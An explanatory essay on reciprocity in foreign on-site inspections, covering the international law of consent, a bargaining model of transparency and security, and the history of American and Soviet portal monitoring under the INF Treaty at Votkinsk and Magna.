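# Reciprocity in foreign inspectors' access to sites inside another state's territory

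## Consent, reciprocity and secrecy in inspections abroad

In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit a place to check facts that nobody can establish from outside. When the inspectors work for a foreign government, the state they visit is the host state and the state that sends them is the inspecting state. Governments have used such visits to count missiles, look for hidden nuclear work, trace exported machinery and read the papers of audit firms. Under recent proposals, the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's AI data centres, which house large numbers of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models.

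Some of these arrangements give reciprocal access, meaning that each state may inspect sites in the other's territory. From 1988, for example, American and Soviet inspectors monitored each other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Under one-sided access, only one state inspects, even if the host receives something else in return. The long-running dispute is over whether a host will accept one-sided access, for how long, and in return for what. The host's power to bargain over these terms comes from law.

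### Why inspectors need permission

A state's officials lose nearly all their official power at its border. The usual authority for this is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. The French steamer Lotus had collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas in 1926, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, a Turkish court convicted its French officer of the watch, and France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over him. The court found for Turkey, but it also said that unless custom or a treaty provides otherwise, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

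By contrast, the Court said, a state acting at home has wide freedom to apply its law to acts committed abroad. Lawyers have argued about that freedom ever since, and the common view today is that a state needs some recognised link to the conduct before it legislates for it. The ban on acting abroad is much less controversial. For example, a government can forbid its companies to sell a machine to a foreign army and punish them at home if they do, but it cannot send an officer into the foreign warehouse to check whether the machine is there.

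Under the law of state responsibility (the rules on what follows when a state breaks an international obligation), a state's valid consent removes the wrongfulness of another state's act, as long as the act stays within that consent. Permission for commercial overflights does not cover a plane full of troops, and permission to visit one workshop presumably does not cover the building next door. The state must consent beforehand or at the time, since approval afterwards only waives the complaint. The consent must actually be expressed, by somebody with authority to give it for the state. A company that invites a foreign official into its server hall does not give its government's consent by doing so.

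Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate a state's consent, but coercion has a narrower meaning in treaty law than in ordinary speech. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if someone obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. The Convention has no such rule for threats to withhold trade, so a host that admits inspectors because it fears losing foreign technology has most likely given legal consent.

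A host state can consent to inspections visit by visit or bind itself by treaty to admit inspectors. If it consents visit by visit, it can usually withdraw permission and refuse later visits without breaking any rule, whereas turning away inspectors it has a treaty duty to admit is a breach.

Inspectors abroad need legal protection as well as entry, because a host could otherwise end any inspection it disliked by detaining the inspector. Lieutenant Demons went ashore because the Turkish authorities asked him to give evidence, and he ended up in custody. An inspector on foreign soil is also exposed to the local police and courts unless the host agrees otherwise, and inspectors handle the kind of information that espionage laws protect. Diplomats are protected by their accreditation to the host state, which a technician visiting for three days does not have. Arms control treaties therefore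 commonly give inspectors a status close to a diplomat's, under which the host may not arrest them or search their papers. In return, the host usually sees the names in advance and can object to some of them.

### Four meanings of reciprocity

Because the host can refuse access, it can ask for something in return. What it asks for is usually called "reciprocity", but the word has at least four meanings.

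The simplest form of reciprocity is an equal number of visits, such as ten a year for each side. This is easy to count and to defend in a parliament, but it can give the two sides very unequal coverage. Ten visits could cover every relevant site in a country that has three, but only a small fraction of them in a country that has three hundred.

Two states can also have the same inspection rights while one needs them far more. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes an example from the Cold War. The American government believed that the openness of American society put it at a disadvantage against the closed Soviet Union, so it favoured inspections, while Moscow resisted them. The Americans would have learned more than the Soviets from equal inspection rights.

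In other cases, the host opens a site in exchange for something other than access to a site, such as money, fuel, sanctions relief or an export licence. American checks on exported technology in China rest on roughly this kind of bargain, in which China allows visits and receives goods. This access is one-sided by the definition above, though a negotiator could fairly call the whole bargain reciprocal.

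The last meaning is legal and concerns the response to a breach. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a party to a bilateral treaty respond to the other's "material breach" by terminating the treaty or suspending it in whole or in part. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, so a single late visa is unlikely to qualify. The state that wants to suspend must notify the other, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, allow at least three months for objections. During the suspension, neither side has to perform the suspended duties, but both must refrain from acts that would obstruct a resumption. In practice, a state can suspend an inspection regime whether or not it has good legal grounds. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future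 of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* recounts that in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not require the duties on each side to match. A host that is paid for access can suspend it when the payments stop, and the paying state can stop paying if it is denied access. The article applies only to treaties, so if the two governments have only an informal understanding, there are no treaty obligations to suspend and either can simply withdraw.

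### What an inspection gives away

Hosts may resist inspections for reasons other than hiding a violation. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a fully compliant host may have good reason to refuse, because an inspector who comes to check one fact will learn others.

Their formal model has one state that might arm (the host) and one that wants to stop it (the inspecting state). In each period, the inspecting state either offers a division of whatever is in dispute or takes some costly action, such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The host chooses whether to open up to monitoring, accepts or rejects any offer, and then chooses whether to arm in secret. Arming costs the host k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the inspecting state still detects it with probability τ, which is higher if the host has opened up to inspectors.

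A deal has to pass two tests. The first is transparency: the host must expect to lose more by cheating than it gains. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

The left side is the most the host could lose by trying to arm. S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming and conflict. The host loses its reward if the attempt succeeds, because new weapons become visible, or if the attempt fails and the inspectors notice. The right side is the host's temptation to try. It equals the chance of success times the improvement in the host's position, minus the cost of trying. The improvement is measured from P, what the host gets if the deal collapses, to W, what it can expect once newly armed. δ discounts the future.

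With the invented values δ = 0.99, λ = 0.1, k = 0.5, S = 10 and W − P = 30, the inequality holds once τ reaches about one in six per period. If the prize for cheating, W − P, doubles to 60, τ has to reach about one in two. Detection never has to be certain, because even a moderate risk of discovery threatens a host that does strictly better under the deal with a loss.

The other test is security. What inspectors learn may improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict, by showing where the host's air defences are or how few shells it has left. If what the inspecting state could gain by exploiting that knowledge and what the host could gain by refusing inspections and arming add up to more than everything there is to share, no division will keep both states in the deal. Openness must therefore be high enough to catch cheating but low enough to keep the host safe. Coe and Vaynman conclude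 that where no level of openness does both, inspections cannot rescue the deal, however sincere the two sides are.

A state can sometimes check another's compliance without entering its territory, by using national technical means: its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence collection. The naval treaties between the world wars limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the yard. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement possible after similar talks had failed in 1964. This method fails for smaller or more ambiguous objects. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the observation that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to curb the military competition without giving up the civilian benefits. An inspector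 has to see more when the two uses are harder to tell apart from outside.

The harm an inspection does to the host state's secrecy depends on what else inspectors can see at the site. A reactor run by a civilian firm in a country with a free press holds few secrets beyond the reactor itself, while a military base in a closed state may reveal the quality of its weapons, the corruption of its officers and the mood of its troops. The nuclear agreement with Iran reflected this difference. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where explosives testing had reportedly taken place.

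Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is the grimmest case for the theory. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, point out that the obstruction clustered around Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. Inspectors had to examine that office because its job was to conceal weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam while the United States was encouraging plots to remove him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the refusals as proof of hidden weapons.

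In the 1980s negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, the United States first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". This was an extreme form of challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site that one party suspects, even if the site was never declared. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials themselves came to dislike the idea when they pictured Soviet inspectors in American factories. In the second round the two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This is an example of managed access, in which a host may cover, switch off or withhold sensitive things as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

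Soviet leaders had also changed their minds, concluding that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country. Such changes make the theory harder to use for prediction, because the severity of the trade-off depends partly on what governments believe about it, and those beliefs can shift within a few years while the missiles stay the same. The historical cases offer strong evidence, in officials' own words, that they worried about exposure. It is much less clear whether anyone could have measured the floor and the ceiling beforehand.

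### A worked example with invented numbers

The model assumes that only the host can arm and only the host admits inspectors. Some cruder arithmetic, separate from the model, helps show what a matching right of inspection might add. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the units have no meaning outside it.

Suppose a host state would gain 40 in trade, security or other benefits from a deal, but lose 70 because inspections would expose its secrets. If the host refuses, the other state imposes a penalty of 20 on it. The host compares the value of accepting with that of refusing.

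| Arrangement | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Host's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided access, nothing extra | 40 − 70 = −30 | −20 | Refuse |
| Matching right worth 40 to the host | 40 + 40 − 70 = 10 | −20 | Accept |
| Matching right worth 5 to the host | 40 + 5 − 70 = −25 | −20 | Refuse |
| One-sided access, with a payment of 35 | 40 + 35 − 70 = 5 | −20 | Accept |
| One-sided access, with managed access that cuts exposure to 30 | 40 − 30 = 10 | −20 | Accept |
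| One-sided access, with a penalty of 50 for refusal | 40 − 70 = −30 | −50 | Accept |

A state that would otherwise refuse foreign inspectors will accept them in exchange for a matching right to inspect if it badly wants to see the other side's sites. Even an exactly equal legal right will not persuade a state that already knows most of what it would find there. Payment and managed access can also secure a host's consent.

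In the row with the heavy penalty, the host also accepts, but it ends up at −30, worse off than if nobody had asked. It therefore has strong reason to obstruct the inspectors in small ways and to expel them when the threat fades. A host at 5 or 10 would be worse off if the deal ended.

The inspecting state also has to compare granting the host a matching right with paying it for access. Suppose inspecting the host is worth 60 to the inspecting state. If opening its own sites would do it harm worth 50, granting a matching right leaves it with 10, while paying the host 35 leaves it with 25, so it would rather pay. If the harm would be only 15, granting the right leaves it with 45, and it should gladly offer it.

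The table does not show that a host may refuse exposure whatever the reward. In Coe and Vaynman's model, whatever the inspecting state adds to the host's reward comes out of its own share of the deal. The more it gives up, the less it has to lose by breaking its promise not to use what its inspectors find. Past a certain level of exposure, a larger reward only makes that promise less credible.

### Whether a matching right is necessary

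A government that lets foreign officials into a weapons plant has to defend the decision to its own military and politicians, and "they let us into theirs" is one of the easiest defences. Coe and Vaynman are sceptical of explanations that stop at domestic politics. They argue that opposition at home is fierce because inspections really do expose the inspected state, and that each side therefore refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger part. According to New Books Network's page on the book, the uncertainty that comes with a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Neither argument isolates the effect of a reciprocal right to inspect. Such a right seems likely to help with sceptics at home, but how much is unknown.

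Reciprocity may also discipline the inspectors, because a state whose own factories will be inspected next has reason to keep its demands modest and its spies off the team. The American retreat from "anytime, anywhere" inspections is decent evidence for this, and the case of Iraq, which had no prospect of sending inspectors to the United States, is at least consistent with it. But fear of equally intrusive inspections at home also leads governments to negotiate for less access, so the inspecting state may learn less than it wanted.

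Supporters of equal rights also point to enforcement, since no international police force will make a state admit inspectors. If both states have inspectors in the field, each can respond to an obstructed visit by obstructing one in the same week and in proportion, without going to court or abandoning the treaty. Withholding a payment can also serve as a sanction, but only while some of the money is still owed.

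A military version of the case follows from the two-sided extension of the model. The inspecting state's advantage in a conflict is at least as large when only the host is open as when both states are, so mutual exposure could make a given level of inspection safer for the host. This is an assumption of the model, not a measured result, and it supposes that the host could make military use of what it learned.

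Some argue that inspection rights need not be equal because governments differ in how much they need the information. If one government publishes its budgets and allows a prying press while the other does neither, identical inspections do not correct the imbalance, and insisting on them may expose the open state's secrets for no purpose. Insisting on equality can also prevent an agreement. Under the Treaty of Versailles, the Allies supervised German disarmament and Germany had no right to inspect them in return. Both British and French officials thought the supervision worked. When governments later discussed general limits on armies and air forces, with inspections for everyone, Britain resisted. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want France to discover the "bareness of the cupboard". The general scheme failed. However, Germany had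 accepted inspectors as a defeated country, and the supervision did not outlast the 1920s.

Payment is the more attractive substitute because it can leave the host better off than before. It suits cases where the host needs something the inspecting state can supply cheaply and where the site holds few secrets beyond the one in question. But once the host has the money, or can buy the goods elsewhere, it no longer has that reason to admit inspectors.

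A state can gain access through pressure, without offering anything in return, if the penalty for refusing would hurt the host more than the inspection. But a threat of attack can lead the host to refuse, because a state that expects to be bombed or overthrown has the most to fear from letting inspectors see its sites. Iraq was under sanctions and intermittent air strikes for most of the period in which it turned inspectors away. Economic threats may carry less of this risk, since information about a factory's layout is of little use in imposing a tariff.

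Coe and Vaynman accept that a third-party monitor could in principle avoid the quarrel by entering the site and reporting only whether the host is complying. But both governments would have to trust the monitor to report a violation and keep everything else secret, and Iraq's experience with the UN inspectors does little to encourage that trust. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that two adversaries have to be open to a deal before the design of the verification can matter.

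## American and Soviet inspectors at missile plants, 1988 to 2001

For some thirty years, the Soviet Union usually answered American proposals for on-site inspection by saying that inspection meant espionage. Nikita Khrushchev said so in 1955, when President Eisenhower suggested that each country let the other photograph it from the air. In the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s, Moscow would accept no more than three inspections a year and Washington no fewer than seven, so in 1963 they settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests and required no inspectors. The Soviet charge had some basis, because an American team sent to find out whether a tremor had been an earthquake or a bomb would also have seen much else on its way to the site.

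Moscow first accepted mandatory foreign inspections for military exercises. In the Stockholm Document of September 1986, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states agreed that any state holding an exercise with more than 17,000 troops would announce it 42 days ahead and invite the others to observe. A signatory could also send four officers to inspect, and the host could not refuse them. Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, counts only five of these challenge inspections in 1987, partly because states in opposing alliances could each make only one per year. The officers inspected troops in the field, not factories, but the Soviet government had given up its right to refuse them and could hardly keep objecting to inspection on principle.

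The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, let inspectors see much more. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side's inspectors could count the other's missiles, watch their destruction and return at short notice to look for new ones.

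Accounts differ on how much inspection Moscow would have accepted. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified papers, the Soviets surprised Washington by accepting its March 1987 proposal for inspection at "any time and place". In April, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more verification than the Americans were ready for. By the spring of 1987, then, the Soviets had dropped the earlier refusal that Coe and Vaynman describe. Maynard Glitman, who led the American delegation, recalled in an oral history, ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), that the Soviets took positions more open than the American ones to score propaganda points. He doubted that they would have carried some of them out. The United States withdrew its demand before the Soviets' willingness could be tested.

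### How Washington narrowed its own demand

In March 1988, Staples sent other departments a secret history of the INF negotiations by the staff of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Staples 1988, *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*). According to the history, the Americans had asked a year earlier for short-notice inspection of every declared missile site, continuous monitoring of some of them, and challenge inspection of "suspect sites".

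A diplomat's memoir in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes "anywhere, anytime" inspection as a deliberately unrealistic demand, pushed by people in the Reagan administration who wanted no agreement. The demand became a problem for them once Moscow looked likely to accept it. Time magazine reported in 1987 that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies were resisting the American proposal for fear that the Soviets would agree to it. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the idea of Soviet inspectors "tramping through" a Martin Marietta missile plant had infuriated his colleagues.

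Each time the American drafters thought of a way the Soviets might cheat, they added a right to stop it, and each right applied to American factories too. Glitman told ADST that under the resulting draft, the United States would have to let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory if they demanded entry in case somebody was building missiles there. Colonel Bob Linhard of the National Security Council staff called this the "Fruit Loops problem".

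On 25 August 1987, the American delegation in Geneva presented a much reduced verification plan. *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, in the Los Angeles Times, gave the official explanation that Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate the missiles entirely, whereas the earlier plan had let each side keep 100 warheads. The argument is reasonable, because under a total ban an inspector who finds one missile has found a violation, but under a ceiling of 100 warheads he also has to know where all the others are. The same newspaper quoted Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger as worrying that the Soviets would use inspections to acquire American technology.

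The secret staff history gives both reasons together. After the July agreement, American officials reconsidered suspect-site inspection. Any such right would be reciprocal, so they weighed what it would reveal in the Soviet Union against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property in the United States. They decided that inspections short of "anywhere, anytime" served American interests better. It is impossible to say how much each reason counted, but the history is unusually direct evidence because officials wrote it for the Senate within months of the decision.

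Because of the retreat, inspectors could go only to places on an agreed list and, in the end, to the gates of one plant. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director conceded that the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviets had no INF missiles hidden on their territory.

### Telling one missile from another at Votkinsk

The August plan had also dropped the idea of stationing inspectors at missile factories, since under a total ban there would be no INF production to monitor. That changed in October, when the Soviet side stated that the first stage of the SS-20, the main missile the treaty would abolish, was "outwardly similar, though not interchangeable" with that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty did not cover. The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city of 100,000 people in the Urals, had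 assembled both, as American officials already suspected. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, mentioned evidence of this in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*.

SS-20 and SS-25 missiles left the plant in sealed canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railcars. The Moscow Times (2012) later explained that the Americans feared a new SS-20 might leave inside a slightly larger SS-25 canister. Satellites could not see inside the canisters. The most useful difference between the missiles was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in an SS-20 and 3.07 metres in an SS-25. The inspectors therefore had to detect this 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister without exposing the rest of the SS-25.

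The two governments agreed on portal monitoring, in which resident inspectors continuously monitor what leaves a plant. Up to thirty Americans could live at Votkinsk, watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. Accounts differ on who proposed this. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987) reports that American negotiators insisted on Votkinsk, while the staff history that Staples circulated says Moscow made the proposal, reviving an earlier American idea. The staff history is probably right, since it came from the agency that ran the talks, which had no reason to give the Soviets the credit.

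Colonel Douglas Englund led the first team to Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. Harahan describes an American compound of about two and a half acres, fifty yards from the main exit, with a road and a railway line running past it. Four people worked each shift, always in pairs, and walked the 4.7-kilometre perimeter. From September the team was mostly civilian. A contractor, Hughes Technical Services, supplied 23 of its 30 members, including engineers, linguists and cooks.

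Sensors and cameras at the gate detected departing vehicles, and infrared beams measured their outlines. Most were too small to hold an INF missile and drove on. If a railcar was big enough, Soviet officials declared its contents, and the Americans measured the car by hand with Soviet escorts present and recorded the results on an agreed form. An X-ray machine called CargoScan was then supposed to measure the missile's second stage inside its canister as a cable pulled the railcar through.

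Eight times a year, the Americans could also pick a canister, have the end opened and look inside. Glitman remembered the number as three or four, but Harahan and the staff history both give eight. He also remembered the sampling experts saying that it was enough, probably meaning enough to catch cheating on a large scale. Suppose eighty canisters left the plant in a year and ten of them held SS-20s. Eight random openings would catch at least one about two times in three, and over two such years the chance would rise to about nine in ten. A single SS-20 among the eighty would go undetected nine times in ten, but one extra missile would hardly be worth the risk of discovery.

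CargoScan was an X-ray machine meant for inspecting missile canisters that stayed shut. When Glitman first suggested such a machine, half joking, a scientist told him that one strong enough to see through a canister would spread dangerous radiation over a wide area. The negotiators included it in the treaty anyway, before anyone had built it, and it was still not working at the end of the first year. The two sides agreed on detailed operating rules in December 1989, and American technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990. In late February the Soviets raised new objections about radiation safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. Image storage may have been their real concern, since most of the images would have been of the SS-25.

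On 1 March 1990, a missile came out of the plant and the American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to X-ray it. The Soviets would not agree that the X-ray machine was ready. The railcar carrying the missile sat in a building on the American compound, under constant watch, until 9 March, when the plant's officials said they were taking it away. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the missile's canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that day. The Americans inspected them by hand but could not X-ray them.

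Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and each government sent experts to Votkinsk. They spent five days there and agreed on technical changes that met the Soviet concerns while leaving the machine able to do its job. By the end of March it was scanning railcars. In Harahan's account, the Americans did not hold up a Soviet inspection in Utah in reply, as supporters of equal rights might have expected. It helped that Peterson had a second way of looking inside the canister during the dispute. The Soviets may still have considered the threat of retaliation, but there is no sign of it in this episode.

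### What the Soviets could learn in Utah

The United States was not building any missile that resembled a banned one, so it had no plant like Votkinsk. It still opened Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, near Salt Lake City, to up to thirty Soviet monitors, a decision Harahan attributes to reciprocity. The treaty let a side without a similar missile offer a former INF production site, and Hercules had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, the main American ballistic missile under the ban, until June 1987.

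A senior American official told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets had thought the American offer was a bluff and had expected Washington to drop its own demand rather than let their inspectors into American plants. In his version, American willingness to open a plant won access to Votkinsk. If the Soviets themselves proposed the monitoring of Votkinsk, as described in the staff history, access to an American plant looks more like a condition they attached to an offer they had already made. Either way, neither side seems to have seriously considered one-sided monitoring.

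At Magna, the Soviet team watched a fenced area of 185 acres, which 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Americans had to declare any vehicle large enough to hold the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across, and send it out along a special road past the Soviet post. There the inspectors checked the cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod. The Soviets had the same right as the Americans to install an X-ray machine but chose not to.

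Monitoring the plant exit in Utah could tell Soviet inspectors very little about the Pershing II that they did not already know. Production had stopped a year before they arrived, and a secret restart would have required much more than this one plant. But Plant No. 1 was still making stages for other missiles, and the larger Hercules complex produced motors for the MX, Trident and Midgetman, all strategic nuclear missiles outside the treaty. A Soviet officer who watched the exit for a few years could learn the size of the larger motors and roughly how many the plant produced. The monitors sometimes examined the motors at close range, in anti-static suits. They could not see how Hercules mixed its propellant or built its casings, and a patient reader of congressional testimony could probably have worked out much of what they did learn.

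Harahan thought reciprocity complicated portal monitoring more than any other kind of INF inspection, because whatever one host did at its plant affected what the other would do. Soviet officials at Votkinsk raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah so often that Englund and his fellow commander, Colonel George Connell, visited Magna on their trips home to see for themselves. Each host built permanent housing for the other's inspectors, and the inspecting side paid for it. The two teams moved in within about two weeks of each other in the spring of 1989.

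The two teams' living conditions were far from equal. The Soviet team had an apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court in the suburb of West Jordan. Its members spoke to service clubs and at a Unitarian church, though American rules forbade them to visit private homes. The Americans lived in dormitories beside a missile factory. Phyllis Sanders, the nurse at Votkinsk from 1991, called living there "the adventure of all adventures", but wrote that the Americans had to ask a full day ahead to leave the compound, that the Soviets refused about half the time, and that escorts came along when they did go.

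The treaty also linked the two plants. Both sides had monitoring rights for up to thirteen years, but both would lose them if, at any time after the second year, the Soviet Union went twelve months without assembling a missile that resembled a banned one. The Soviet right to monitor Magna therefore depended on production at Votkinsk. This makes sense only if the negotiators saw Votkinsk as the plant that needed checking and access to Magna as what the Soviet Union got in return.

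### Equal rights and unequal numbers

In the last days of the talks, the two delegations argued over which containers inspectors could open. Inspectors looking for a hidden missile stage need the right to open any container big enough to hold one, so the smaller the stage they may look for, the more containers they can open. The Soviets wanted to open containers that could hold the smallest stage of a Pershing, but refused the Americans the same right for the smallest stage of an SS-20, on the ground that they never took the SS-20 apart. Glitman told ADST that he walked out. He did not think Congress would accept a treaty that let the Soviets open smaller containers than the Americans could. His Soviet counterpart, Alexey Obukhov, ran after him, and they settled the dispute that night.

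Visits to declared sites followed three rules. At the start, each side could inspect every site on the other's list once, to check the declared numbers. Later, each could watch the destruction of missiles and confirm that a site had closed. Article XI of the treaty also gave each side a quota of short-notice inspections at current and former sites: twenty a year for the first three years, fifteen a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The Soviets had resisted short notice, arguing that the host needed time to arrange transport and prepare the site. The Americans replied that an inspection without surprise was not worth much, and they got a gap of a few hours between naming a site and arriving there.

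| | On the Soviet side | On the American side |
|---|---|---|
| Sites open to the first round of inspections | 130 | 31 |
| First-round inspections, July and August 1988 | 114 | 31 |
| Resident monitors allowed at one plant | 30 | 30 |
| Short-notice inspections a year, 1988 to 1991 | 20 | 20 |
| Missiles destroyed by 1991 | 1,846 | 846 |

The site and inspection counts come from Harahan, and the missile totals from Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. In the first round, the number of visits depended on the number of sites, so the Americans made nearly four times as many as the Soviets. Equal quotas favored the Soviets, because twenty inspections a year could cover nearly two thirds of the American sites on the original lists but only about 15 per cent of the Soviet ones. Washington accepted this, perhaps because a host that never knows which site will be inspected next has to keep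 all of them in compliance.

Up to six times a year, at American request, the Soviet Union had to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and roll out the missiles so that the United States could check by satellite that none of them was an SS-20. The United States had no matching duty because it had no road-mobile intercontinental missiles.

The Soviet Union also destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Richter calls the principle "reciprocity of results". Both sides had to reach zero together, with equal ceilings along the way, so the side that began with more had more to destroy. Gorbachev's generals complained about the imbalance, and especially about the 239 new SS-23s, which by Soviet reckoning had a range of only 400 kilometres and should not have been in the treaty. But the National Security Archive also reports that the Soviet military supported the treaty,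 because American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes. It is therefore hard to use the INF Treaty as proof that matching inspection rights persuade a state to admit inspectors. The treaty gave the Soviet Union both the right to inspect American sites and the removal of the Pershing II, and the removal was surely worth more to it.

### Soviet inspectors in Western Europe

Nearly all the deployed American missiles were in Western Europe, so Soviet inspectors would have to visit bases in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. None of these countries was a party to the treaty, and the United States could not consent to inspections on their behalf.

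Washington wanted to keep the treaty strictly bilateral, and neither it nor the allies wanted five separate negotiations with Moscow. The staff history that Staples circulated describes their two-part solution. On 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty was signed, the five countries signed an agreement with the United States in Brussels accepting inspections on the treaty's terms. Each of them then exchanged diplomatic notes with the Soviet Union, in which the basing country agreed to admit the inspectors and Moscow promised that they would follow the treaty's rules on conduct. The United States exchanged identical notes with East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where the Soviets kept missiles.

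The allies had also influenced the rules beforehand. They had asked awkward questions about the first American inspection plan, and the American delegation showed them its draft of the inspection protocol before giving it to the Soviets. According to Brookings (2016), such consultations continued throughout the negotiation, making the American positions very much a joint product. The protocol gave inspectors immunities and let them bring their own equipment, but also protected the sovereignty of the basing countries and sensitive information at the sites. Neither side could use more than half its yearly quota of short-notice inspections in any one basing country.

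The countries that hosted American or Soviet missiles had to admit inspectors but gained no right to inspect in return. Soviet officers inspected the cruise missile base at Greenham Common in Berkshire, but Britain gained no right to inspect anything in the Soviet Union. American inspectors likewise visited sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which gained no right to inspect anything in the United States, though these two states presumably had much less freedom to refuse. The best-known example of reciprocal inspection therefore included seven host states with no matching right, and five of them were democracies that could have refused.

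The five countries instead received the destruction of the SS-20s within range of their cities, and the United States inspected the Soviet Union on the alliance's behalf. The visits exposed little that belonged to the five, because the missiles and the secrets about them were American. This arrangement is unusual, which limits what the case can prove. West Germany owned 72 older Pershing IA missiles, which it promised to scrap so that the treaty could go ahead, but it kept them out of the inspections.

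### After the inspectors left

Both sides had destroyed their last INF missiles by the end of May 1991. Inspections continued until 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, though by then American monitors had a separate right to stay at Votkinsk under the treaty on strategic arms. The negotiators chose thirteen years because, by Glitman's account, their experts thought that any missiles the Soviets had hidden would be obsolete by the end of that period. The ban itself had no end date, but from 2001 each government had to rely on its national technical means and on a joint commission where it could raise complaints.

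The treaty ended over an American accusation, made publicly in 2014, that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. The United States later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied the accusation and made its own, including that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Darya Dolzikova argued in *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, that the expiry of inspections had done real damage. American suspicions dated from 2013, and she thought that if inspectors could have visited within the first year, the two governments might have settled the matter quietly, before Russia deployed the missile and both had staked their reputations on it.

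Extending the old inspection rules past 2001 would not have been enough to catch the 9M729. The short-notice inspections covered sites from the 1987 lists, and Russia did not need to develop a new cruise missile at any of them. Catching it would have required the right to inspect undeclared sites, a right Washington gave up in August 1987 to keep Soviet inspectors out of American factories.

Before the Helsinki summit of July 2018, some arms control specialists proposed that Russia show the 9M729 in exchange for the United States showing its launchers in Romania. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, doubted that an inspection would have helped and expected the exchange to make things worse. Whether a missile complied with the treaty depended on how far it was capable of flying, which the treaty did not define precisely and nobody can determine by looking at a missile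 in a hangar. American experts had already decided, without having seen a 9M729, that it could fly too far, and Podvig could not imagine a closer look changing their minds. He thought Russia would more probably give them evidence for their case.

Russia could not easily admit a mistake either. Podvig believed that Russia had tested the 9M729 from a standard launcher for the Iskander-M, a shorter-range missile that it had deployed widely. Under the treaty's rules, one such test would make every launcher of that type illegal, so scrapping the two or so battalions of 9M729s would not have put Russia back in compliance.

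Podvig also thought that Russia had never flown the missile beyond 500 kilometres and had violated the treaty by accident, through poor oversight of its arms industry. American intelligence officials disagreed in November 2018, describing long flights from a fixed launcher followed by shorter ones from a mobile launcher, which looked to them like deliberate concealment. If they were right, Podvig was wrong about the flights and Russia's intent, but his point about inspection holds up. At Votkinsk, inspectors could settle their question by measuring the length of a stage. In January 2019, Russia showed journalists and foreign officers what it said was the 9M729's canister and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, saying that a static display could not show how far the missile flew.

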